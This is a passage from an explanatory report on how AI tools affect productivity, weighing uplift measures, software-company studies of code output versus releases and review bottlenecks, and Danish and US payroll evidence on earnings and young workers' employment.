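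Task substitution, a shift towards work that AI has made faster, could explain why people report larger gains in speed than in value. METR gives the example of an academic who spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the same work would have taken 156 hours, so she can accurately say that she worked 3.9 times as fast. But she would never have spent three weeks building the website by hand, so her work is probably not 3.9 times as valuable. METR expected many such cases and was surprised that the gap between reported speed and value gains was not larger.

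Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, a note by two METR researchers, separate three measures:

- Uplift on old tasks is the time that a worker's pre-AI tasks took without AI, divided by the time they would take with it.
- Uplift in value is the value of what the worker produces with AI, divided by the value of what they produced in the same hours before.
- Uplift on new tasks is the time that the worker's current tasks would take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.

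They prove that, under certain assumptions,

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

METR illustrates this with a software engineer who works eight hours a day, four on documents and four on code changes. AI doubles her speed on code but doesn't change her speed on documents.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time per document | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Time per code change | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
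| Documents per day | 4 | 4 |
| Code changes per day | 4 | 8 |

Her old list of four documents and four code changes takes 8 hours without AI and 6 with it, an uplift of 33%. Her new list of four documents and eight code changes would take 12 hours without AI and takes 8 with it, an uplift of 50%. The gain in value depends on how much the extra code is worth. If value is the square root of the product of documents and code changes, it rises 41%, from 4 to about 5.7.

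The lower limit holds because the engineer could have kept her old mix of tasks. AI would let her do a third more of everything, which by assumption would be worth a third more. If she chose a different mix, she must have thought it at least as good. The upper limit holds because, before AI, she could have done two thirds of her new list by hand in eight hours, for two thirds of its value. She chose her old list instead, so the old list was worth at least two thirds as much as the new one, and the new list can be worth at most 1.5 times the old one.

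The proof assumes that doing twice as much of every task is worth twice as much, and that workers know how much AI helps with each task and choose the most valuable mix. METR's first trial gives reason to doubt the second assumption, because developers chose to use AI on tasks where it slowed them down. People may also spend time on a tool now to learn it for later. METR acknowledges that such behaviour could reverse the order of the three measures.

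The three measures differ more as AI's help becomes more uneven across tasks. Suppose a code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, a document always takes an hour, and the engineer still divides her time equally between the two. The uplift is then 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks. A survey asking how much longer her current work would take without AI would give the largest figure.

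When people use AI for new tasks, the speedup can exceed the increase in value by any amount. Cunningham and Whitfill call work that people do only because AI has made it quick "Cadillac tasks". One of them started building personal apps once the model Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app in one attempt. Each app would once have taken him months, but he had built almost none before, which suggests they were never worth much to him. They think such tasks may partly explain why workers say they feel 2 to 10 times as productive while national productivity grows modestly.

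Heavy users appear to do many tasks with AI that they would not otherwise have done. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), the study of seven staff members' sessions with Claude Code, also examines eight code changes by one person. Without AI, that person would not have done the equivalent of 3.5 of them, which made up about 47% of the estimated time the person's sampled work would have taken without AI. According to an internal survey at Anthropic, 27% of the work its staff did with Claude would not have been done otherwise.

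A trial that assigns tasks people would have done anyway measures uplift on old tasks, so it should give a lower limit on the gain in value. METR's trials don't quite do this, because the developers knew when they listed their tasks that they might be able to use AI. METR thinks the lists may lie somewhere between old tasks and new ones.

### From one task to a whole job

Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, gives a formula for how a speedup on some tasks changes a worker's total output in the same number of hours:

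output with AI ÷ output without AI = ((1 − s) + s × β^(ε − 1))^(1/(ε − 1))

Here s is the share of working time that the affected tasks took before AI, and β is the speedup on them, so β = 5 means they take a fifth of the time. The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. The formula assumes workers divide their time in the best way.

At ε = 0, the worker needs all her tasks in fixed proportions, so this is the pure bottleneck case. Suppose each product release needs a certain amount of code and a certain amount of discussion with customers. Writing twice as much code is useless unless she also holds twice as many discussions. With ε = 0 the formula becomes

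1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/β)

This is the same as uplift on old tasks, because the mix of work stays the same in both cases. If AI makes her five times as fast at 11% of her work, her output rises by 1 ÷ (0.89 + 0.022) − 1, or about 10%.

At ε = 1, the exponent 1/(ε − 1) is undefined, so we use the formula's limit, β^s. This gives 5^0.11, or about 1.19, a rise of 19%. (METR gives about 17% for its version of this calculation, which uses the logarithm, 0.11 × ln 5 ≈ 0.177, as an approximation.) She still spends 11% of her time on the faster tasks but gets more of them done. At ε = 2, where she can usefully shift time towards those tasks, the rise is 44%.

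The next table gives total output as a multiple of its old level when the speedup is always fivefold.

| Ease of substitution | s = 11% | s = 50% | s = 90% | s = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0 | 1.10 | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5 |
| ε = 1 | 1.19 | 2.24 | 4.26 | 5 |
| ε = 2 | 1.44 | 3.00 | 4.60 | 5 |

Researchers could estimate ε by recording how workers spend their time before and after they get AI. In the 11% case, the tasks that AI speeds up would shrink to about 2% of the worker's time if ε is 0, stay at 11% if it is 1 and grow to 38% if it is 2. The estimated gain also depends on whether the 11% share was measured before or after AI arrived. If it was measured after, the results reverse, with a gain of 44% at ε = 0 and 10% at ε = 2.

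Cunningham warns against using a single value of ε for very large speedups. He imagines a machine that turns lead into gold and makes gold 99% cheaper. People now spend almost nothing on gold, so the gain calculated from their current budgets is almost zero. If they spent 1% of their income on gold after the price fell, the gain calculated from their new budgets would be equivalent to a doubling of income, because that gold would have cost their entire income at the old price. Neither figure is right, and a better estimate requires knowing how much gold people would buy at each price in between.

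### The same speedup, three forecasts

The figures of 11% and fivefold come from METR's account of Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains*, a study of 100,000 conversations with the Claude chatbot. Claude estimated how long each task would have taken with and without AI, and the average estimated saving was 80%. Anthropic matched the conversations to lists of tasks by occupation and calculated that US labour productivity could grow by an extra 1.8% a year for ten years. This assumes that the whole economy adopts AI within a decade and that the models never improve. The two camps disagree about both assumptions, so the forecast can't help decide between them.

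METR thinks the estimate is probably too high for a different reason. Anthropic applied the rate of time savings in conversations to all work of the same type, but people bring Claude the parts that suit it. A translator may save 80% of the time on the paragraphs she pastes into the chatbot and much less on the rest of her translations. The conversations also don't include any time she later spends checking the result.

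In a January 2026 report, Anthropic repeated the calculation with other values of ε for the tasks within each occupation. With the same speedups, the extra growth was 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points a year at ε = 0.5, 1.8 points at ε = 1 and 2.2 to 2.6 points at ε = 1.5. A separate adjustment for tasks on which Claude failed lowered the 1.8-point estimate to 1.0 to 1.2 points. Anthropic chose these values to show how much the result depends on ε and did not measure them.

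A measured speedup on one kind of task is therefore consistent with both views. A supporter of the slow-diffusion view can accept that AI makes some tasks five times as fast and still argue that ε is low, because most jobs contain steps that nothing else can replace. The fast-transformation view requires s to approach 1, at least in AI research, as well as a high ε. With s at 11%, even ε = 2 gives a one-time gain of 44%, which is large but not radical.

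The remaining human share matters more as AI gets faster. In the table, with s = 90%, a fivefold speedup raises output to between 3.6 and 4.6 times its old level, so ε makes fairly little difference. A hundredfold speedup raises output to between 9 and 90 times its old level. If s rises to 99% at that same speedup, the range narrows to between 50 and 99 times.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this for AI research. It treats research tasks as complements, with an elasticity of substitution between 0 and 1, and assumes that better technology reduces the share that only humans can do. Progress can then continue despite bottlenecks if that share falls fast enough. The model shows what the fast view requires but provides no evidence that the share is falling that fast. It also leaves out the possibility that research runs short of computing power for experiments.

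Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate that second constraint in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Here the elasticity describes how well more thinking can replace more computing power. Their main model suggests that it can do so easily, which makes rapid self-improvement plausible. An alternative model, which uses the same limited data but allows for experiments growing with the leading models, puts the elasticity close to zero. That suggests self-improvement would stall without more computing power.

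The share could also approach 1 in AI research and stay low elsewhere. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish the narrow abilities needed to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. They think self-sustaining acceleration is more likely to come first in the narrow abilities, because computers can check that work more easily. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this result, since they expect most of the delay to come in deployment.

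METR's survey doesn't determine s or ε, because technical workers would be about equally likely under either view to say that AI has made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The formula also uses a fixed list of tasks. On the slow view, AI could speed up nearly everything on a programmer's 2021 list while her job fills with new work. Researchers who measured s only on the old list would miss the new work and conclude that the bottleneck had almost gone.

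## Software companies: more code, few more releases

If programmers work faster but often on less valuable tasks, their employers should see a large increase in code and a smaller increase in finished software. Researchers can check this at software companies, whose systems record each change to the code, who reviewed it and when it reached users. Several groups have used such records to trace AI's effect from writing code to finishing the software, and they find that most of the gain is lost before the software is finished.

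### Random access to Copilot

The largest randomized evidence from companies comes from trials of GitHub Copilot when it offered only autocomplete. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company, covering 4,867 developers. Each trial gave access to a random group of developers, who completed about 26% more tasks than those without it. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, note that less experienced developers gained the most in these trials, another case of skill compression.

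Even with thousands of people, 26% is a rough estimate, because some developers produce many times as much as others. In one large set of GitHub data, the standard deviation of weekly commits is three to nine times the average. If it were three times the average and researchers simply compared two equal groups totalling 4,867 people, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 17 percentage points on either side of the estimate. Researchers can narrow the interval by adjusting for each person's earlier output, but the result for any one of the three companies is still much less certain than the combined figure.

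*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng et al., 2023), an older and better-known laboratory study, found that Copilot cut the time to write a basic web server by 56%. At that rate, a developer could write 2.3 times as many servers in a day. A 26% rise in completed tasks corresponds to only 21% less time per task, if working hours stay the same. The two results are compatible because a programmer's week includes meetings, old code and unclear requests as well as small programs written from scratch.

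Random assignment doesn't show what the extra tasks were worth, and developers can raise the count by splitting their work into smaller tasks. METR avoided the second problem by fixing the list of tasks in advance. The trials also tested a tool that companies have since largely supplemented with agents. The studies that follow cover agents, but none randomized who used AI.

### From code to features at 700 companies

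Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard studied more than 700 software companies from 2021 to March 2026. Their data came from Jellyfish, which sells managers software for tracking engineering work. They used 300 million work events to compare each company before and after it introduced AI tools, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026). The companies chose when to introduce the tools.

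| Measure | Change after companies introduced agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 30% more |
| Commits | 20% more |
| Pull requests | 23% more |
| Time from pull request to merge | 49% longer |
| Review comments per pull request | 35% more |
| Share of employees who review code | 14% higher |
| Closing of issues and epics | No significant change |

An issue is a recorded piece of work, such as a bug to fix, and an epic is a large feature made up of many issues. Both are closer to what a customer receives than a line of code is. UA.News reports in *Study: AI agents increased code volume by 30%* that Chen and Stratton also found no change in the size or complexity of these items, which counts against the idea that each closed issue now contains more work. A result that is not significant does not rule out a small rise in finished features.

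Chen and Stratton conclude that "code review becomes the bottleneck", as quoted in TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. The average time to review and merge a pull request rose from 7.03 days to 10.48. Under Little's law, the number of pull requests open at any moment equals the number arriving per day times the average wait. A company that received 10 a day would have had about 70 open at once. With 12.3 a day and the longer wait, it would have about 129.

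But the delay alone can't explain the missing features. Once the queue stops growing, as many pull requests leave it each day as enter it, so the company merges 23% more changes, with a delay of three and a half days. If it still finishes no more features, there must be another reason. Developers may need more pull requests for each feature, perhaps because they have to correct the AI's work, or the extra pull requests may be for work that nobody recorded as an issue. Reviewers are also developers, so reviewing other people's code leaves them less time for their own. It's also possible that the queue was still growing, in which case some of the features were merely late.

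Jellyfish offers further explanations in a post about a preliminary version of the research, which covered 500 companies. Design decisions and coordination between teams may limit delivery more than coding does, developers may use the saved time for extra testing, and cautious companies may give AI mostly low-risk maintenance work. Business results may also take longer to appear. These explanations are all plausible, but they have different implications, because extra testing has value even if customers get no new features, while a feature that is waiting for another team has none yet.

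The comparison also gets weaker towards the end of the period. By March 2026, 95% of the companies had introduced agents, so few were left to show what would have happened without them. If an economic slowdown or a change in management held back features at the same time, Chen and Stratton would find it hard to separate its effect from AI's.

Estimates of how much extra code AI produces also differ widely. Jellyfish's *Better Code, or Just Bigger?*, an analysis of more than 500 companies done with OpenAI staff, reports that full adoption of AI tools was associated with 113% more pull requests per developer, almost five times Chen and Stratton's figure. Companies where everyone uses AI are unusual, and probably differ from others in more than their tools. At the other extreme, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, used a program to detect AI-written Python functions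 in public code. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the US but had raised developers' quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%.

The disagreement comes partly from what researchers count. The systematic review *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* lists 187 measures of productivity or related concepts, and a typical study uses five of them. Studies that claim to measure productivity rely mainly on time and on counts of output such as lines of code and commits. The review also found little direct evidence in 12 leading conferences and journals, where only one of 3,746 papers explicitly examined AI's effect on developers' productivity and met the review's other criteria.

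### From lines to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) gives the fullest account of where the gain disappears. The researchers studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code. They used internal records from Microsoft, which owns GitHub, to see when developers began using Copilot's tools. For other tools, they looked for traces in public code, such as the settings file that Claude Code reads.

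The economists matched each new user with a developer who had been about as active in the same week a year earlier. Developers from the same year would have been a risky comparison because many of them were probably using AI without leaving a trace. The economists then compared how much each developer's output changed from their own earlier average. The table gives the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

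| Output per week | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not estimated | 1.3 times |

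With all the tools, developers write 17 times as much code but publish only 30% more releases, which are finished versions of a program packaged for others to use. Some of the extra code is padding, since agents tend to write longer code than people do, but that can't explain why pull requests rise much more than releases.

Developers chose when to adopt, and they may take up a new tool just as they begin a busy project. To see how much this timing could inflate the estimates, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a tool for packaging software that doesn't use AI. Commits settled about 23% above their earlier level after developers adopted Docker, compared with 109% for supervised agents. Even if busy periods explain the whole Docker increase, most of the agents' effect on commits remains. The autocomplete estimate is also broadly in line with the randomized Copilot trials,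 but this check isn't fully independent because Demirer and Musolff worked on those trials too.

The combined figures need more caution than the separate ones. Demirer and colleagues added up effects measured on different people, with autocomplete users from 2022 and agent users from 2025, rather than following one group through all three kinds of tool. The figures are also averages of each developer's percentage change, so a hobbyist who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as a professional who goes from 50 to 100. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active.

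For Claude Code, the estimate for releases covers only 2,800 of roughly 17,300 users, because the economists could calculate a percentage change only for developers who had published at least one release in the weeks before adoption. This excludes anyone who published a first program because AI had made it possible, so the estimate would miss much of the gain if AI mainly helps people who had never finished a program. Claude Code users published 29% more releases, while users of Codex and of GitHub's supervised agent published about the same number as before. The tools may differ, or Claude Code may have attracted more skilled developers.

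To explain the pattern, Demirer and colleagues model each stage as a combination of material from the stage before and human work on that material. If the earlier stage grows by a factor A, the next one grows by

[θ × A^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − θ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here θ measures how heavily a stage depends on the previous stage's output, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between that output and human work. The values θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25 best fit the autocomplete figures. The low σ means that more code is a poor substitute for people's time, as in the bottleneck case of the previous section.

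Autocomplete users wrote 3.3 times as much code. With these values, the formula, applied once for each of the five steps from lines to releases, predicts 9.1% more releases. Even with unlimited code, it would predict only 9.4%, so in this model autocomplete already provides nearly all the gain possible from writing code faster. Releases rose more with supervised agents, by 20%, because agents also help with later steps such as preparing pull requests. The model is only a sketch, since it fits two parameters to five observations and assumes that developers don't shift their own time towards the stages where work piles up.

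### Apps that few people use

Because a release doesn't show that anyone wanted the software, Demirer and colleagues collected monthly data on new apps. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. New apps on the Google Play Store recovered from about 42,000 to 60,000 a month after a long decline. SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, showed no acceleration.

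Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the stores. The economists counted ratings for Apple apps because they couldn't see downloads. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than 10 ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than 10 downloads from 18% to 31%.

Demirer and colleagues infer that the additional apps brought consumers little benefit, even by giving them a better choice of niche products, but their own figures leave some room for doubt. The share of Apple apps that reached 10 ratings fell by a third, from 21% to 14%, so more apps reached that modest audience than before if the number of new apps rose by more than half. By April 2026 that number had at least doubled. More people may therefore have found a small app that suited them, while total use stayed flat because their time was limited.

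The economists also can't tell whether the new apps are poor or just hard to find. App stores have limited room at the top of their search results, and people hear about new programs slowly. The data leave out software that companies build for themselves or sell to other businesses, which may account for much of the value. But the data do show that review is not the only obstacle, since a developer who works alone and needs nobody's approval can publish an app in a weekend and still have no users.

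### A company that set out to double its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told several hundred engineers to use AI to double their productivity, measured by merged pull requests per engineer, within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers regard the results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average because the company put no limit on spending on AI tools and had many new projects.

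Developers who made any pull requests in a month averaged 21.2 in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, which is 2.09 times as many. That ratio includes the effects of everything that changed at the company in the meantime. Developers weren't randomly assigned to use AI but decided when to start and how much to use it. He and colleagues compared developers using difference-in-differences, and their main estimate is that AI use at the April 2026 level multiplied pull requests by 1.46. Other methods gave estimates of the average increase after adoption ranging from 14% to 42%, and the lower estimates were not clearly distinguishable from zero.

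When managers announce that they will count something, employees can produce more of it without producing more value. He and colleagues found little sign that developers had done this in the obvious ways. If developers had split their work into smaller pieces, pull requests would have shrunk, but the median size grew from 35 lines to 61. Developers worked only about one more day a month. They produced more features as well as routine changes, although bug fixes increased faster. The researchers could not tell whether developers were clearing old bugs or repairing new ones that AI had introduced, because they had no issue-tracking data. They also could not say what the additional code achieved for customers.

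The age of the code mattered more than the developer's seniority. AI raised output by about 44% in projects begun since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. Gains did not differ significantly between junior and senior engineers, unlike in the Copilot trials. The weak result in older code is consistent with the slowdown METR found on mature projects, although the newer projects also used more modern programming languages and tools.

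Two studies disagree about why the gain grows over time. At the company He and colleagues studied, the gain began with a jump of about 12% when developers started using AI, and the rest came as they gained experience. Demirer and colleagues found that the output of people who had adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. They credit better models more than practice. Gains that arrive with each new model fit better with the fast-transformation view, while gains that people have to learn fit better with the slow-diffusion view. He and colleagues could not separate the effect of new models from that of experience, because each new model arrived while developers were also using AI more. When they tested for an effect in August 2025, a month without a new model, they found one as large as those for the real releases.

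### Who reviews the code

At this company, the bottleneck quickly moved to code review. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company responded by having software do much of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. Because the total had also tripled, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

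Human review also decreased. People left written comments on 39% of pull requests before and 21% afterwards, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about half. He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and AI-written pull requests were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. These measures are coarse and can miss security holes and code that will be hard to maintain in two years.

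AI had a much smaller part in review at Chen and Stratton's companies, where people still did most of the work. By March 2026, 80% of the companies used some AI tool for reviewing code, but AI agents left only 23.3% of review comments. Infobae reports that agents took part in 10.8% of pull requests, while UA.News reports that they were responsible for that share.

AI may already be producing much of the extra discussion that people have to read in code review. Reviewers left 35% more comments per pull request after agents arrived. If that count includes comments by AI, and AI wrote 23.3% of them, then people wrote only about 4% more per pull request than before (1.35 × 0.767 ≈ 1.04). This calculation is rough because it combines an average over the whole period after adoption with a figure for its last month.

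Reviewers elsewhere are also paying less attention to each line. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracks between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter, starting in early 2024. Human comments per thousand lines fell both for pull requests with signs of AI and for those without. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI throughout the period, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI. That gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, so a few very productive people apparently account for it.

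Developers had noticed the shift from writing code to checking it before autonomous agents were common. Vella and Blincoe surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 answered both times. Most participants (82%) said they spent less time writing code. They described new work in directing the AI and in judging and correcting its output, which Vella and Blincoe call supervisory engineering. The answers are impressions from volunteers who already used AI, but they help explain why a tool that writes code in seconds can leave developers almost as busy as before.

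### A lasting or a passing bottleneck

On the slow-diffusion view, these studies show what happens when one step in a long process becomes much easier. Companies must still decide what to build, check that it works and persuade people to use it. If AI takes over review, another of these steps will become the bottleneck. Use of new apps has stayed flat, which supports this view, because better review would not give people more time to use them.

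Supporters of the fast-transformation view can answer that people review AI's code because it still contains many mistakes, and that both the mistakes and the reviewing are temporary. The company that He and colleagues studied went from mostly human review to mostly automated review within a year. Chen and Stratton also expect much of the bottleneck to shrink if AI's code becomes good enough to need less checking, although their data to March 2026 show no such improvement. Weak demand for new apps matters less to this view, since an AI company that writes software for its own research doesn't need outside customers.

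Demirer and colleagues' results partly support both views. Supervised agents raised releases twice as much as autocomplete did, as one would expect if newer tools help with later stages. But the gain in commits grew even more, so the percentage gain in releases was about 28% of the gain in commits for autocomplete and only about 19% for supervised agents. The autocomplete figure for releases is imprecise, and the comparison could easily change with another year of data.

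The results so far do little to separate the views. *AI 2027*, which takes the fast view, predicted that coding would advance first and that companies would look much the same in 2026. Suppose a large rise in code and a small rise in releases by early 2026 had a 70% chance under the slow view and a 50% chance under the fast one. The likelihood ratio would be 1.4 in favour of the slow view, which is too close to 1 to be meaningful evidence.

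The share of pull requests that reviewers send back for changes would be more informative than the amount of code. That share nearly doubled at the companies Chen and Stratton studied after they introduced agents. If it returned to its old level as newer models arrived, while AI did more of the reviewing and companies finished more features, the bottleneck would look temporary. If it fell but the number of finished features stayed flat, the limit would be deciding what to build or finding customers, as the slow-diffusion view suggests.

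Faster merging alone would not settle the question, because a company can merge faster by checking less. Researchers would also need to count failures after release, such as outages and security flaws, for at least a year. Suppose that by 2028 most companies merged AI-written code with little human review and finished twice as many features as in 2025 without more failures. That outcome might be three times as likely under the fast view as under the slow one. The ratio would not be much higher, because software companies can test and replace a product within days, and the slow view could still hold for hospitals and courts.

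## Earnings, hours and jobs in administrative and payroll records

Software companies' records show how much code reaches users, but tax and payroll records can help show whether programmers earn more for writing it and whether companies hire fewer of them. They also cover many other occupations. The two best-known studies of such records seem to disagree. In Denmark, workers who used chatbots fared no differently in pay or hours from those who did not. In the United States, employment of the youngest workers has fallen well behind in the jobs most exposed to AI.

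### Chatbot users in Danish tax records

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked Danish workers' survey answers about chatbots to monthly tax records of their earnings, hours and occupations. They invited 115,000 workers to answer questions in late 2023 and again in late 2024, using the digital mailbox through which the national statistics office can survey every Dane. Each survey drew about 25,000 complete responses from some 7,000 workplaces. The workers were in 11 occupations that chatbots can help with, including accounting, software development, journalism, office clerical work and teaching.

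Denmark is a good place to look for early effects, because firms can hire and fire cheaply and most workers in the study negotiate with their employer every year.

People who had used a chatbot for work earned about 7% more than similar people who had not. But they had earned more before ChatGPT existed, so chatbots can't explain the difference. Humlum and Vestergaard used a difference-in-differences comparison and found that the gap did not grow after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. With records up to June 2024, they ruled out average effects on earnings larger than 1%. Their estimates for single occupations are less precise and generally rule out only changes of more than 6%.

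*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) extended the records to December 2024 and again found effects close to zero, even among people who used chatbots daily or said they saved more than an hour a day. This version rules out only effects larger than 2%, which looks odd given its six extra months of data.

The paper does not explain the weaker bound, but it probably results from the methods used and not from an effect beginning to appear. The 2025 version compared users with all non-users and estimated one average effect for the whole period after ChatGPT's release. The 2026 version compares users only with non-users whose employers did not encourage chatbots, and it estimates 2023 and 2024 separately, so each estimate rests on less data. Both versions also allow for the fact that users' earnings were already growing slightly faster before ChatGPT, and any error in that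 trend accumulates over time. An error of 0.05 percentage points a month would reach 0.6 points after one year and 1.2 after two.

### From time saved to higher pay

One reason these results differ from the trials in which AI made people much faster is that most people use chatbots lightly. In the 2025 version, users reported saving an average of 2.8% of their working hours. The typical user used a chatbot only every third or fourth day, and users saved about 25 minutes on the days they did. Average savings ranged from 0.6% for teachers whose schools did not encourage chatbots to 6.8% for marketing staff whose employers did.

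The other reason is low pass-through, which is the share of a productivity gain that reaches workers as higher pay. Humlum and Vestergaard compared how much time workers said they had saved with how much they thought chatbots had changed their earnings. Only 3% to 7% of the gain seemed to reach their pay, with the higher figure where employers encouraged use. The expected effect on earnings is then

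effect on earnings = productivity gain × pass-through

If 7% of a 2.8% gain passes through to earnings, earnings rise by about 0.2%. Someone earning 40,000 kroner a month would get 78 kroner more, but the study could rule out only changes of more than about 400 kroner. The table repeats the calculation with other rates that Humlum and Vestergaard cite for comparison.

| Pass-through | Where the rate comes from | Pay rise from a 2.8% gain | Gain needed for a 1% pay rise |
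|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Danish workers' answers, lower figure | 0.08% | 33% |
| 7% | Danish workers' answers, higher figure | 0.20% | 14% |
| 10% | Swedish records, gains specific to a firm | 0.28% | 10% |
| 26% | Swedish records, gains specific to a worker | 0.73% | 4% |
| 100% | Textbook competitive labour market | 2.8% | 1% |

The Danish rates are only workers' impressions, and Humlum and Vestergaard say they lacked the statistical power to measure pass-through in the tax records. Multiplying the rates by the time saved therefore roughly reproduces what workers said about their pay. But the conclusion doesn't depend on those rates, since even the higher Swedish rate implies a pay rise of less than 1%. If the reported time savings are right, the study rules out the textbook case, in which pay rises as much as productivity. It can't rule out a productivity gain of 10%, because at a pass-through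 of 7% that would raise pay by only 0.7%. With the 2026 bound of 2%, even larger gains could go undetected.

So the Danish result is more informative about how employers set pay than about how much AI helps. An employer who doesn't know that a worker uses a chatbot has no reason to raise that worker's pay for it, and time saved doesn't always become extra output. Pay can respond sooner where clients set a new price for each job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study of an online freelance platform on which writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release.

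Low pass-through can't explain the result for hours, because a firm can cut hours without sharing the gains with its staff. Humlum and Vestergaard found no change in total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, and ruled out effects larger than 2%. But an effect that large would have been surprising even at those workplaces, because a 2.8% time saving among users averages out to less across a whole workplace, and the comparison workplaces had chatbot users too. About 41% of workers had used a chatbot at workplaces without any encouragement, training or company chatbot.

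### New tasks and new occupations

The title of the 2026 version refers to how much changed at work while pay and hours stayed the same. About 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Some of those tasks existed only because of AI. About 8% of users had taken on such work where the employer did nothing to promote chatbots, and roughly twice that share had where the employer promoted them. Marketing staff prompted chatbots for product descriptions, and lawyers wrote rules for using chatbots. Teachers, including some who had never used a chatbot, tried to detect homework written by AI.

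About a third of this new work was checking AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and another quarter was fitting chatbots into the workplace. Humlum and Vestergaard compare this to a productivity J-curve, in which firms first spend time on training and reorganization and see the gains later. This fits the slow-diffusion view well, although time spent checking homework for AI use may never produce a gain. Supporters of the fast-transformation view can also agree that people in ordinary jobs needed time to adjust to the chatbots of 2024.

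Chatbot users were also more likely to change occupation. By December 2024, they worked more in their latest occupation than non-users did in theirs, by about 4% of a full-time job, because more users had recently switched. After allowing for existing trends, the economists found a difference of only 1.3%. Chatbots may have helped people enter new fields, but newcomers may also use chatbots more because they have more to ask. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. Most of that difference may be unrelated to AI, since people often change occupation for better pay.

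### Young workers on American payrolls

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. The records covered between 3.5 and 5 million Americans a month, up to June 2026. Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, also led the customer-support study. The economists ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could speed up, and divided them into five groups. They found no sign of widespread job losses. Since November 2022, employment had grown by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth.

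Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap.

Employment fell among young workers because employers hired fewer of them, not because those who already had jobs left more often. The losses occurred mainly in occupations where people ask Anthropic's Claude to do a task for them, rather than where they mostly use it to improve their own work. Base pay barely changed, but the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid jobs exposed to AI.

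Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which students learn from books, more easily than tacit knowledge. A tool can help junior workers and still reduce demand for them, as with beginners on freelance platforms.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) call their findings "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates" in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the update. They compare occupations, and exposed occupations differ from others in many ways besides AI.

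### Interest rates, remote work and education

The Stanford team first published its findings in August 2025. Google economists replied that interest rates were responsible (Fortune, 2026). American rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, so employers may have stopped hiring juniors because borrowing had become expensive. Another explanation is remote work, which may make firms less willing to hire beginners. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and employment weakens considerably once they account for remote work.

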